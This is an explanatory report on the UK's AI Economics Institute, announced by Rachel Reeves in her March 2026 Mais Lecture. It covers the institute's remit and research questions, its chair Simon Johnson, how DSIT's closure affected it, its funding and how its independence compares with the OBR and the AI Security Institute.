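# The UK's AI Economics Institute, announced by Chancellor Rachel Reeves in March 2026

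## What did Rachel Reeves announce on 17 March 2026?

The AI Economics Institute (AIEI) is a British government research body that studies how artificial intelligence affects productivity, jobs and growth. Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (the UK's finance minister), announced it in a lecture in London on 17 March 2026. The government set it up on 8 June 2026 with the economist Simon Johnson as chair, according to its founding paper, published that day (AI Economics Institute, 2026). On 20 July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, replaced Reeves with John Healey, and she left the government, according to *Ministerial Appointments* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

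The institute had two parent departments, HM Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The Treasury, which the Chancellor heads, is the finance and economics ministry. DSIT, then under Liz Kendall, was responsible for policy on AI. *Defence rebel Healey handed No 11 in Burnham's shock first move* (Ingham, 2026), a Business Matters magazine article on Healey's appointment, reported that Burnham was abolishing DSIT and that Kendall was out of government.

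In this report, productivity means output per hour worked. Adoption means the use of AI by firms and workers. Exposure means the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Exposure can be much higher than adoption. For example, a payroll clerk whose employer has bought no AI tools may be highly exposed but not use AI at all. The difference matters because, according to the AI Economics Institute's first research plan, most people expect AI to raise productivity, but there is still little evidence that it has done so in firms or whole economies, and much depends on adoption.

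### The lecture and its argument

Reeves made the announcement in the Mais Lecture, an annual address at Bayes Business School, part of City St George's, University of London. The series began in 1978 and honours Lord Mais, a former Lord Mayor of the City of London. Bank of England governors, prime ministers and Friedrich Hayek have given the lecture, and Reeves was the first person to give it twice, according to Bayes Business School's *Chancellor unveils new approach to regions, Europe and AI at Bayes*. She gave her first, "Economic Growth in an Age of Insecurity", on 19 March 2024, while in opposition, as Armstrong (2024) reported for the university.

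Reeves (2026) began the second lecture, *Mais Lecture 2026*, with productivity. She argued that since the 2008 financial crisis Britain has had the sharpest slowdown in productivity growth of any country in the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, mainly because it invests too little. For most of the past three decades it has ranked last or close to last in the G7 for public and private investment combined. She blamed a "passive state" that left markets to themselves and a belief that a few prosperous places could support the whole economy. She also argued that austerity, Brexit and stop-go capital spending held investment down further after 2010. She proposed an "active and strategic state", meaning a government that picks sectors to back, spends public money to attract private money, and rewrites the rules on planning, energy, finance and work.

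Few people would dispute the complaint about growth. In *Growth Mais-day*, a response for the Resolution Foundation, a think tank that works on living standards, Hale (2026) calculated that GDP per person had risen only 0.8 per cent since its pre-pandemic peak. That rise took six years, but would have taken about seven months on the earlier trend. Hale also noted that the plan did not quite fit the diagnosis of low investment, because Reeves offered little new on raising private investment and said almost nothing about tax policy.

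What she offered instead were three "big choices", the areas where she thought government action could do most for growth over the next decade.

- **Regional growth.** Reeves promised £2.3 billion for new City Investment Funds in the North and the West Midlands, and a plan, due with the 2026 Budget, to let regional leaders keep a share of some national taxes. Raising productivity in the northern city regions to the national average would, she said, make the economy £40 billion bigger.
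- **AI and innovation.** This part of the speech contains the institute.
- **Closer ties with the EU.** Britain would align with EU regulation where doing so raised growth, where the future direction of policy looked stable and compatible, and where it did no harm to national security. Going its own way would be "the exception, not the norm".

Reeves (2026) set out the same three choices again in *Rachel Reeves Mansion House 2026 speech* on 14 July, six days before she left office.

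### What she said about AI, entrepreneurs and workers

Reeves called AI "the defining technology of our era". Her case was that it could raise productivity across the entire economy and could also change how people come up with new ideas in the first place. Britain could ignore it and let other countries own it. It could leave everything to the market and let "a super-wealthy few" decide who gains. Or the state could take a hand, which was her choice, and she divided the resulting strategy into four parts:

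1. Build enough computing capacity to protect sensitive data and avoid depending too heavily on others.
2. Compete in the fields where British firms are already strong, such as AI applications, chip design and cyber security.
3. Speed up adoption, with the aim of the fastest rate in the G7.
4. Equip workers to gain from the change and limit the risks to them.

The second part was an industrial policy pitch and had nothing to do with studying the labour market. Reeves listed what the UK offered entrepreneurs with a new AI product in mind: competitive visas, tax-favoured share options, limits on the clauses that stop employees from leaving for a rival, £500 million for AI businesses, and government departments willing to be a young company's first customer. She then said they should "come to the UK", the line that made the headlines. She also promised "Growth Labs", in which ministers could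 temporarily amend regulations so that firms could test new technology.

Reeves announced the institute in three sentences in the fourth part of the speech, after acknowledging that people fear for their jobs and their children's jobs. She said the government was setting up a new AI Economics Institute, "building on the example of the AI Security Institute", the government body that tests advanced AI models. The new institute would draw on leading experts to "closely monitor" AI's effects on productivity and labour markets. It would also help ministers to "act swiftly and appropriately" so that the transition would leave working people better off.

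Reeves did not give a budget, an opening date or a chair for the institute, or say which department would run it. The government cut some party-political passages from the published text and marked each cut. None of the marks is in the AI section, so there is no sign that she said more about the institute than the three published sentences.

The three sentences give little detail, but they make the institute responsible for monitoring and advising, and leave action to ministers. The government added forecasting, a larger task than monitoring, when it wrote the remit in June.

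For workers, Reeves listed measures the government had already announced: an ambition to train up to ten million people in AI skills, £27 million to help employers fill or create technology jobs, and AI scholarships at universities. She said every part of the AI strategy aimed to give people a share in the prosperity AI could create, through better jobs and better public services. She did not forecast how many jobs AI would create or destroy. Among those who would need new skills, she listed people whose jobs technology will change, people in jobs it creates, and small business owners. She did not list people whose jobs disappear, though they are presumably most at risk of "losing out", and the closest she came to mentioning them was a warning of "bumps in the road".

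### The £2.5 billion

On the morning of the lecture, the Treasury published a press release, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic ‘big choices’*, which led with a "record" £2.5 billion for AI and quantum technologies. The release does not mention the institute, so it gives no basis for counting any of the £2.5 billion as the institute's funding. The most likely explanation is that officials wrote the release as a preview and kept the institute for the speech.

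About £2 billion, four-fifths of the money, is for quantum computing and related technologies rather than AI. These technologies use the physics of very small things to calculate or measure. The government has promised to spend up to £1 billion of the £2 billion on large quantum computers from British companies that manage to build them at commercial scale. Just over £1 billion more, spread over four years, is for research, skills and facilities. In its release, *UK’s "Quantum leap" to help beat disease, deliver high-paid jobs*, DSIT listed over £500 million for quantum computing and over £400 million for sensing, navigation, skills and infrastructure. It also listed £205 million for sensing and navigation and £125 million for networking, but did not make clear whether the £400 million included these sums.

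The remaining £500 million is the Sovereign AI Fund, which offers British AI companies finance, computing power and other support.

Less than half of this money was new. Schomberg (2026), in *UK's Reeves to pledge 1 billion pounds for quantum procurement*, reported for Reuters the evening before the lecture that £1 billion of the quantum money was old and that the government had announced the AI fund the previous year. *Industrial Strategy 2025*, by the trade body techUK, also lists the AI fund's £500 million as part of the June 2025 Spending Review. Digital Watch's *UK Government commits up to £2 billion to quantum technologies* reports that UKRI, the public research funder, confirmed the four-year quantum money in December 2025. The new part was a promise to spend up to £1 billion on buying quantum computers, and the government will spend most of that only if the machines work.

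The quantum purchasing programme opened its first phase on 27 March, with contracts of up to £14 million each, according to PostQuantum. The government had launched the AI fund by 17 April, according to *UK government launches GBP £500m Sovereign AI Unit* (Williams, 2026).

Some press coverage ran these announcements together. The Press Association story *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* (Learmouth, 2026) put the call to entrepreneurs, the institute and the £500 million into its opening sentence. Each item is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily think that Reeves had founded a £500 million institute to attract start-ups. The next day, *Fiscal devolution, AI and closer ties with the EU* (Markson, 2026), in the trade title Civil Service World, treated the three separately and described the institute simply as a monitor of productivity and labour markets.

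### First reactions on jobs

On the morning of 17 March, before Reeves spoke, junior Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson responded to fears that AI would cause major job losses, especially among graduates and people in junior office work. He told Sky News that big shocks such as the industrial revolution had changed the kinds of work people do, but "you don't see job losses overall", according to LBC's *Minister plays down job losses as Chancellor prepares to commit to AI*. He also pointed to official forecasts that the total number of jobs would rise over the next five years.

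The total number of jobs can rise even while new graduates have a bad few years. Unemployment can rise too, if the workforce grows faster than the number of jobs. Tomlinson gave the example of AI letting a company hire six or seven people where it would have hired ten, and said the others would have "new opportunities to go to". Morning Star's *Reeves banks on AI despite jobs fears* (2026) fairly observed that he did not say where those opportunities might be. His answer holds only if other employers are hiring, in places and at skill levels that suit the people turned away, and a historical analogy cannot establish that.

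Parliamentarians, as well as the left-wing press, were worried. A week earlier, Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Treasury Committee, called AI "an increasing concern" in an exchange about young people out of work, according to Hansard's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2026). Reeves put youth unemployment at over sixteen per cent. In late February, a peer complained in the House of Lords that the government did not seem to have tested a scenario in which AI destroys jobs faster than it creates them, according to Westminster Brief's *AI Labour Market Changes*.

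Businesses responded more warmly but had different concerns. The employers' group CBI (2026) welcomed the support for adoption. In City AM's *Reeves AI push risks outpacing delivery, industry warns*, executives backed the direction but doubted that firms had the skills to use AI well or that successful start-ups would stay in Britain. One survey in the same article found that employees spent almost as long checking AI output as using the tools. If that is typical, the checking would cancel out much of the productivity gain that Reeves was counting on.

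The sharpest criticism came from Giles Wilkes of the Institute for Government, a think tank on how government works. In *The Good, the Bad and the Unrealistic*, Wilkes liked the ambition on AI but thought Labour too fond of new bodies, because setting up an institute for something "does not ensure" that it happens. He also called it unrealistic to promise that everyone would share in AI's gains, and asked readers to imagine a politician of the early 2000s saying the same about the internet. That is a little harsh, since Reeves had worded the promise as an aim. The criticism fits her third sentence about the institute better, where she spoke of making sure that working people come out ahead, which no research body can do. Hale asked for less and welcomed the monitoring, but warned that policy would have to move quickly if unemployment rose as far as some people fear.

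The government was already monitoring AI's effects on the labour market through a DSIT team called the AI and the Future of Work Unit. Parallel Parliament's *Employment* (2026) records a written answer from 19 March, two days after the lecture, in which Baroness Lloyd of Effra still named the unit as responsible for this work. The new institute absorbed the unit in June.

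## What is the institute asked to do?

In a written statement to Parliament on the day of the lecture, Reeves (2026) said the institute would work with the Future of Work Unit to understand AI's effects on productivity and labour markets. By 8 June the unit had become part of the institute, and the government published two papers that day setting out the institute's wider remit. *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* gives the mission, structure and partners, and the prospectus gives the research plan.

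### From monitoring to a wider remit

The mission in the AI Economics Institute introduction is close to the one Reeves described in March. It covers productivity and labour markets, and now also growth. The prospectus adds four more large subjects.

The institute is meant to study firms and market structure, including whether AI is helping new companies break into markets or leaving a few large ones with most of the profits. It is also meant to study trade. Britain is strong in services and other knowledge work that AI is likely to affect, but it buys more AI services and infrastructure from abroad than it sells, so some of the gains could go to foreign suppliers.

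The prospectus also covers how income is split between capital (people who own businesses and other assets) and labour (people who earn wages), and it includes the public finances among the outcomes to model. It gives no reason for including the public finances, but an obvious one is that Britain raises much of its tax from wages, so a shift from wages to profits could reduce tax revenue even while the economy grew.

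In March, Reeves said the institute would help make sure that working people came out ahead. In the June introduction, this promise became a question to investigate, with "a key consideration" being whether the gains are shared broadly across regions, income groups, sectors and generations.

The institute's list of subjects grew again on 30 November, when Andrew Western, answering for the Department for Work and Pensions, added living standards (UK Parliament, *Labour Market*, 2026).

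### The two functions

The institute's first function is to gather and analyse evidence on how AI is affecting the British economy. Most existing estimates measure only exposure, meaning how much work AI could affect. According to the prospectus, the institute plans to collect evidence on actual use, including how deeply firms have built AI into their work. It will draw on official statistics, administrative records and, where it can get them, company data.

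This work should produce three kinds of output:

- **Regular indicators and dashboards.** These would show adoption and economic effects by region, sector and demographic group, and help officials spot changes quickly. The dashboards are for use across government, and the prospectus contains no promise to make them public.
- **Studies of adoption.** The institute would measure what happens when firms and workers start using AI, and would also analyse research by others.
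- **Better statistics.** The institute would support the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which faces some awkward measurement problems. If an accountant uses AI to give better advice for the same fee, for example, the official figures may show no increase in output. Money that a firm spends on reorganising its work is also hard to count as investment.

The second function is to develop models and scenarios. A model here is a set of equations that connects assumptions about AI, such as how quickly firms adopt it, to results for the whole economy. A scenario is one possible path through such a model. The institute plans to develop scenarios for the short, medium and long term with the Government Office for Science, the AI Security Institute, the Bank of England and others.

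The prospectus sensibly requires these scenarios to differ in how the economy adjusts as well as in how fast firms adopt AI. For example, young lawyers would fare very differently in two scenarios where law firms adopt AI at the same speed. In one, the firms cut their fees, sell more advice and keep their trainees. In the other, they leave their fees unchanged and stop hiring trainees.

Ministers need scenarios as well as evidence because evidence arrives late. A dashboard can show that firms hired fewer graduates last year, but a minister deciding how many training places to fund needs some idea of the next five years. Scenarios can provide that, but without evidence their results depend heavily on untested assumptions.

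### The research questions

The prospectus lists twelve priority questions, eight under evidence and four under modelling. They fall into six groups:

- **Adoption:** how AI use varies between firms, sectors and regions, and what determines its pace and depth.
- **Productivity:** how large the effects are, how they come about, and why some firms and sectors gain more than others.
- **Workers:** what happens to tasks, wages and movement between jobs, which groups gain or lose, and what "pro-worker AI" would require.
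- **Income and profits:** how the returns divide between capital and labour, and whether profits concentrate in fewer firms.
- **Britain's position in the world:** what AI does to trade and competitiveness, and how far the country depends on others for computing power, energy, talent and supplies.
- **The future:** how AI's capabilities might develop, how effects on firms and workers add up, and what range of outcomes is plausible for the whole economy.

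Some of these questions already have partial answers. The ONS recently found that not knowing what to use AI for remains a key barrier to adoption, according to the *June Newsletter* (2026) of the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), a research body. Others are much harder to answer, as three of them show.

**What does AI do to productivity?** A good answer might be that accountancy firms that adopted AI in 2025 raised their output per hour by three per cent more than similar firms that did not, mainly through faster routine work. (The numbers are invented.) Similar firms are hard to find because early adopters are often better managed, and many would have grown faster even without AI. If the institute simply compared adopters with all other firms, it would attribute to AI gains that came from good management.

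National figures do not show how much AI has raised productivity. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) reports that productivity growth exceeded two per cent last year. AI may have contributed, but the Budget also reports that business investment has risen by 7.5 per cent since the start of the Parliament, and new equipment raises productivity with or without AI. One year of growth is not enough to separate the two effects.

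**What happens to workers?** To answer this well, the institute would follow individual workers over time. It might find that, of every hundred customer service staff whose employers adopted AI, eighty kept their jobs, twelve found other work at lower pay and eight were still unemployed two years later. (These numbers are invented too.) It would then compare them with similar staff at employers without AI, because people also lose jobs when interest rates rise or a big client leaves.

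That takes years of records on individuals. The companies that have pledged to help the institute have offered only aggregated data, according to the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026). Totals for a whole company cannot show where a particular person went next. Company records also leave out people who were never hired. If a firm uses AI instead of hiring ten graduates, it has no leavers to report, even though ten people missed out on jobs.

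**What range of outcomes is plausible for the whole economy?** The answer should estimate output, employment, prices and government borrowing under slow, medium and fast adoption, and state the assumptions behind each result. The government's existing estimates fall far short of this.

In October 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs that productivity growth could be 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points higher if firms adopt AI and invest in data, as UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. Narayan called the estimates "hugely uncertain" and said they amounted to £55 billion to £140 billion of extra output in 2030. An MP had asked about an earlier government figure of £400 billion, from a 2023 report that Google commissioned.

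Four months earlier, in *Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*, Reeves had attributed the same range of percentage points to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But she said the £140 billion gain, the government's main figure, would come by 2035, not 2030. The British economy produces roughly £3 trillion a year, so £140 billion is a little under five per cent of it. At 1.3 points a year, a gain of that size would take about four years, and a full decade would add around £400 billion if people worked the same hours. The 2030 date therefore fits much better.

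AI companies consider far larger effects. Anthropic's scenarios range from 2.4 to 15.4 per cent annual economic growth, according to *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026), an article from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. The scenario with the highest growth also has 12 per cent unemployment. Past data cannot show which scenario is most realistic, because no advanced economy has experienced anything like the most extreme one. The institute can still show which assumptions produce the differences and look for early signs of which are proving correct.

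### What "pro-worker AI" means

One of the twelve questions concerns "the conditions for pro-worker AI", a term the prospectus does not define. The closest to an official definition comes from the Pro-Worker AI Adoption Prize, which DSIT announced in the same week. According to IFOW, the prize rewards AI adoption that strengthens workers' capabilities alongside productivity.

For example, a company can buy a system that answers customers' calls and then cut its call centre staff, or it can buy one that suggests answers to new recruits so that they can handle difficult calls sooner. Both may raise productivity, but only the second makes the workers' labour more valuable, at least at first.

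Simon Johnson, the institute's chair, expects the market to lean towards AI that replaces workers. He told the South China Morning Post that the likely "default" was for AI to replace many people who do fairly routine tasks, and that office workers at the start of their careers were among those most at risk (Wong, 2026, *Nobel laureate Simon Johnson on the AI race and China’s ‘over-automation’ problem*). If he is right, pro-worker AI will not happen on its own, so it makes sense to ask what would bring it about.

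Whether a tool is "pro-worker" depends on whether the test is skill, pay, control over the work or the number of jobs, and a tool can pass one of these tests and fail another. A tool that helps each recruit handle twice as many calls strengthens their capabilities, but the company will need fewer recruits unless customers make more calls. Those who remain may earn more, or they may do the same job under closer supervision for the same pay.

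The prize's wording favours skill, though a trade union might reasonably put jobs and pay first. The institute needs to choose a definition of "pro-worker AI", or measure skill, jobs and pay separately, before it can identify the conditions for it. Separate measures would probably be more useful, since ministers could see when a gain in one came with a loss in another.

### The limits of the remit

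The government put four limits on the institute's work.

Departments make policy decisions, and the institute supplies evidence and analysis. Its research agenda is supposed to follow the questions that arise from government priorities, which should keep the work useful but may leave little room for questions that ministers would rather not ask. The government later used wording a little closer to advice. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), it promised £10 million a year for work on how AI will affect employment and industry, and on "how Britain needs to prepare". The sentence does not name the institute, though the description fits it.

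The institute concentrates on the UK and uses evidence from other advanced economies where that helps. On 31 August the government announced plans to open the institute to cooperation with the other G7 countries, according to the UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*. The plan covers sharing information and evidence, but only where this is in Britain's interest.

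The institute tries not to duplicate work that universities or companies can do equally well. Plenty of such work already exists. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, for instance, publishes a series called "AI Economic Indicators" and updated it in June. A British copy of a general AI index would add little. The institute's advantage is its position inside government, where it may be able to use tax and survey records that outsiders struggle to access.

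The institute will publish only "selected analysis", where that "supports open debate". The government can therefore keep some findings private, which matters for the institute's independence. It also matters for the research, because outside economists cannot check unpublished models.

The prospectus has no priority question on four of the nine "Grand Challenges" that Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal proposed for economists in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (2025): decision-making power, information flows, safety risks and human well-being. It at least partly covers the other five, which are growth, innovation, income distribution, international economics and the transition. Leaving safety to the AI Security Institute is reasonable, but omitting well-being is stranger, given that Reeves had promised to make working people better off. The Bennett School article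 makes a related complaint about the whole field, that few economists ask what the higher productivity will be for.

### No timetable or measures of success

The only deadline in either paper is the end of June 2026, for a working group with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. There are no dates for the dashboards, the first scenarios or answers to any of the twelve questions, no publication schedule, and no measure of whether the institute has succeeded.

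The AI Economics Institute presents the prospectus as an "initial research outlook" that will change as AI develops and evidence builds up. It was still hiring, so it could hardly have promised results by a given month, and a rigid plan for studying AI would soon be out of date. But it could have promised to publish its indicators twice a year, or to report annually on which questions it had made progress on. Without a commitment like these, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the institute is delivering, and Wilkes identified delivery as the government's problem with growth.

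Later official statements did not fill the gap. On 30 November, Western answered a question from the Labour MP Catherine Fookes about how the government was monitoring AI's effects on graduate and entry-level jobs. Western described the institute, an AI taskforce and several training schemes, but gave no figures for either kind of job and did not say when the institute would have any.

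## Who runs the institute, who pays for it and how independent is it?

The institute is a unit inside the government, not a separate legal entity. In June it belonged jointly to HM Treasury and DSIT. The government modelled it on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which Rishi Sunak's government created in 2023 to test advanced AI models. Few civil servants could do that work, and ordinary civil service pay would have attracted few people from AI companies. Sunak's government therefore put AISI inside a department, with civil servants running the administration and outside researchers hired on higher pay. This did not require a new law.

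The AIEI will likewise combine civil servants with outside researchers, analysts and economists, according to the AI Economics Institute introduction. Its need for outsiders is a little different, because the government already employs thousands of economists. But economists who also understand how firms use AI are much scarcer and can earn more elsewhere, so the freedom to recruit from outside should still help.

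Simon Johnson chairs the institute. Below him, a director will run its operations and a chief economist will lead the analysis. An advisory board will bring in people from universities, business and "labour market institutions". In June the government named only Johnson, promised details of the board "in due course" and gave no staff numbers. It appears to have named no one else by early December.

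The director is the most important person not yet named. Johnson is a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the United States, so the director will probably make most of the daily decisions about hiring, data and deadlines.

### The Future of Work Unit

The institute inherited a team and a work programme from DSIT's AI and the Future of Work Unit. The government launched the unit in early 2026 to work across departments, with a panel of outside advisers. One adviser came from Prospect, a trade union for engineers, scientists and other specialists. Markson, in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*, quoted the adviser as saying that workers could benefit from AI if they had "a real voice in the process". The adviser also wanted a national workforce plan so that cuts to junior jobs would not cause shortages of senior staff later.

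In a House of Lords debate on 25 February, a peer asked whether AISI, which had focused on the safety of advanced models, had the expertise to assess AI's wider risks. The peer also asked what consultation it was carrying out with unions and businesses. According to Westminster Brief, the minister replied that the Future of Work Unit was the government's "centre of expertise" on AI and jobs. So the labour market brief belonged to a very new team, separate from AISI and its technical knowledge. Reeves announced the institute three weeks later.

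The unit was only a few months old when the institute absorbed it. Its work continues as a "dedicated workstream", and the institute has promised to keep up the unit's contacts with trade unions and businesses.

The merger puts research on jobs closer to the Treasury, which controls the money for retraining and benefits. It also makes jobs one subject among several in a body with a strong interest in growth. It is unclear whether unions will keep a formal role. The founding paper does not mention the unit's panel, and "labour market institutions" could mean either unions or public bodies that deal with employment.

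### Simon Johnson

Johnson comes from Sheffield but has spent most of his career in the United States. He was chief economist of the International Monetary Fund in 2007 and 2008. In 2024 he shared the Nobel Prize in economics with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson for research on how institutions form and affect prosperity. He co-directs the MIT Stone Center, which studies inequality and the future of work.

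In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Johnson argued that technology that makes firms more productive raises wages only under two conditions. They attacked the idea of a "productivity bandwagon", the belief that such technology always raises wages.

The first is that the technology makes an extra worker more valuable to the employer. Suppose a call centre has 100 staff who handle 5,000 calls a day, or 50 each. It buys software that answers half the calls, and now needs only 50 people for all the work. Total calls per worker have doubled to 100. But a fifty-first employee would add almost nothing, because there are no more calls to answer, so the firm has no reason to hire or to raise pay. Now suppose the software instead helps staff to fix faults that once required an engineer's visit. The firm can sell a new service, and each extra worker brings in more money than before. (The numbers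 are invented.)

The second condition is that workers have enough bargaining power to claim some of the gain. Acemoglu and Johnson supported this with evidence from a thousand years of history. In medieval Europe, better mills and farming methods mostly enriched landowners and the church. In early industrial Britain, wages barely rose for decades while output grew. Wages caught up later in the nineteenth century, as new industries created new kinds of work and workers gained unions and votes.

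In a policy memo from the same year, *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?*, Acemoglu, David Autor and Johnson turned the argument into proposals for the United States. They wanted the tax system to stop favouring machines over employees, more public money for research on tools that assist workers, and a centre of AI expertise inside government. Johnson now chairs a similar body in Britain, and "pro-worker AI" is among its research questions. MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI, explained* likewise tells managers that AI can make workers more capable, but only if leaders design and use it to support human judgement.

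Other economists are more optimistic. Automation has often lowered prices, and customers then spent their savings on other things, which created jobs nobody had planned. It is also hard to tell in advance whether a tool will help workers or replace them. Spreadsheets, for example, replaced a lot of bookkeeping but made accountants more useful. A government that tried to steer firms towards the kind of AI it preferred could easily back the wrong tools.

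In an interview that Wong published in July 2026, Johnson said it was "very early in the process" and that nobody yet knew for sure what AI would do to jobs. He gave banking as an example. He expected banks to keep people who manage client relationships, but said AI could already do much of the work of preparing statements, adjusting accounts and answering customers. He also thought compliance work was at risk.

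That matters in Britain, which has a large banking industry. *Healey vows AI will not 'leave workers behind' in £600m Budget package* (Koopman, 2026) reports that Barclays announced plans in October to cut 5,000 jobs in an efficiency drive involving AI. The plan fits Johnson's expectation, though the total does not show how many would have gone without AI.

Ministers' language has also moved closer to Johnson's. In March, Tomlinson used the industrial revolution to reassure people that jobs would not disappear overall. By October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was warning that Britain must avoid repeating that period's painful transition for workers, Koopman reported. This is close to the argument of *Power and Progress*, although nothing shows that Narayan took it from Johnson.

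Having Johnson, whose views are well known, as chair makes the institute less likely to ignore the people who lose out from AI. But if it finds that AI is harming junior workers, sceptics will say that he expected this before he saw the evidence. The institute could answer them best by publishing its data and methods.

In "The Quiet Coup", a 2009 article in The Atlantic, Johnson argued that the big banks had in effect captured the US government. His experience writing about industry influence may be useful at the institute he chairs, which works closely with four of the largest AI companies.

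### What happened when DSIT closed

Six weeks after the institute opened, Reeves and Kendall were out of government and DSIT was closing.

At first, DSIT's closure looked like a merger with the business department. Jones (2026) reported in *Reynolds returns to a beefed-up business brief as Burnham axes DSIT* that Jonathan Reynolds had returned as business secretary with science added to the job. The headline of Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026) also described a merger that excluded digital policy. On that account, Reynolds's department would have been the obvious new home for DSIT's half of the institute.

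The official fact sheet, which came out on 22 July, made the answer less obvious. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the government split DSIT's work mainly between three departments:

- **The Cabinet Office**, which supports the Prime Minister and coordinates the government, took AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector, and AISI.
- **The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST)**, the new name for the business department, took science and innovation.
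- **The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport** took telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service.

The fact sheet does not mention the AI Economics Institute, and neither the August release nor the October announcement of new funding made clear which department shares the institute with the Treasury. The Cabinet Office looks more likely, since it is now responsible for both AI strategy and AISI, but DBIST is also plausible because the institute studies firms, trade and growth.

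The new Chancellor, Healey, has kept his predecessor's institute, and the Treasury is still involved. At a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina on 31 August, he confirmed the plan to open the institute to G7 cooperation, according to the UK government. He later found more money for research on AI and jobs.

The missing parent department could cause practical problems. In June, people who wanted to ask about the institute or work there had to email a DSIT address, which suggests that DSIT was handling at least some of the recruitment. Another department now has to take on that work. The government also needs to make clear which minister answers for the institute. When Catherine Fookes asked about graduate jobs in November, the reply came from the Department for Work and Pensions, which is not one of the institute's founding departments.

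Parliament had wider concerns about the closure. Peers used an urgent question in the House of Lords to press the government to explain its funding and strategy for AI and science, according to Saran (2026), in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*. Three cabinet ministers wrote to the Science and Technology Committee about the changes on 8 September. A week later the committee took evidence from witnesses including the president of the Royal Society and the head of the Institute for Government, according to UK Parliament's *Machinery of government changes* (2026).

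Burnham also brought AI policy closer to himself by creating an AI Taskforce in a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet to drive the government's overall AI strategy. Lord Vallance became the taskforce's chair on 24 July, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). In August, Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported that a senior official, Ollie Ilott, would lead it.

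The taskforce could give the institute's research a powerful audience. It could also leave the institute with little influence on decisions, especially if the Treasury and the Prime Minister's office disagree about AI. For example, the institute will study whether AI's gains reach every part of the country, but Burnham has moved local growth policy from the Treasury to No.10 North, a new part of the Prime Minister's operation. The officials who most need the institute's regional findings may now work outside both departments that founded it.

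### The budget

The government published no budget for the institute in March or in June.

The first funding figures came in October, just before Healey's first Budget, and they do not match. On 24 October, HM Treasury announced £10 million a year for work on how AI will reshape jobs and industry. The sentence announcing this gives no end date and does not name the institute. Ingham (2026), in *Healey to unveil AI package with £100m biosecurity lab in Budget*, repeated the figure without linking it to the institute. Koopman also reported the £10 million a year, and is the only source for an "additional" £23 million over three years explicitly for the institute.

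Over three years, £10 million a year comes to £30 million, which is £7 million more than Koopman's figure. There are at least three ways to explain the difference:

1. **The £23 million is the new part of the £30 million.** The other £7 million would be money that the institute or the Future of Work Unit already had. This fits the word "additional".
2. **The budget grows over time.** The institute might get £3 million in the first year and £10 million in each of the next two, which also makes £23 million.
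3. **The two sums are separate.** The government would then be spending £53 million over three years, with £30 million of it on other work about AI and jobs.

The first explanation seems most likely. The third is possible, but it would be odd for the Treasury to pay for a second large programme on almost the same subject as the institute's. A reasonable working figure for the institute is therefore £8 million to £10 million a year.

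Assuming each employee costs £100,000 a year in salary, pension and overheads, £8 million would pay for 80 people. The institute also plans to commission outside research and build data systems, so 40 may be more realistic. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances, has around fifty staff. An institute of 40 to 80 people would be large enough to do original work, though twelve broad research questions would still be a lot for it to cover.

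The AIEI's £23 million is less than four per cent of a package that Koopman put at more than £600 million. In the same package, the Treasury gave AISI an extra £120 million, about five times as much. The AIEI's funding is closer to the £18 million for a chip design academy and the £30 million for local AI partnerships.

AISI needs expensive computing power and engineers whom AI companies also want to hire, while economists mainly need data and time, so the gap does not prove that ministers care five times as much about security as about jobs. The Treasury did not state the period for AISI's £120 million either, so the annual gap could be larger or smaller. If the £10 million a year is separate money, the government's new spending on AI and jobs would be £53 million over three years, and AISI's £120 million would be a little more than twice that.

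Still, the institute's budget is modest compared with AI's potential effect on the economy. The government has said that AI could add up to £140 billion to the economy. Even £10 million a year would be less than £1 for every £10,000 of that potential gain.

### How independent is it?

The OBR and AISI are useful comparisons because the OBR is independent by law, while AISI is part of a government department.

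George Osborne set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in 2010, when he was Chancellor. Until then, the Treasury had made its own forecasts, and many economists suspected Chancellors of choosing optimistic ones. The Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 gave the OBR "complete discretion" over how it does its main job and a right to the government information it needs. The Chancellor appoints its chair, but the House of Commons Treasury Committee can block the appointment or a dismissal.

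The arrangement already covers AI. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the Treasury had requested an OBR assessment of AI's effects on the public finances. The minister Emma Reynolds replied that the OBR was responsible for all the judgements in its forecasts, including those about AI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Economic Situation* (2025).

AISI, which tests AI models, has no such protection, and its leaders work closely with ministers. In September 2026, Jade Leung became both its vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which drives the government's AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

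| | OBR | AISI | AI Economics Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Parliament | None of its own; part of the Cabinet Office | None of its own; shared between the Treasury and a second department |
| Who chooses the chair | Chancellor, with the Treasury Committee's consent | Government | Government |
| Who sets the agenda | Parliament sets the main duty; the OBR decides how to do it | Its leaders, within government priorities | Its leaders, guided by "live policy questions" |
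| Who decides what to publish | OBR | AISI, within government | No published rule; only "selected analysis" will come out |
| Can it compare policy options? | No, the 2011 Act forbids it | Yes | Yes |

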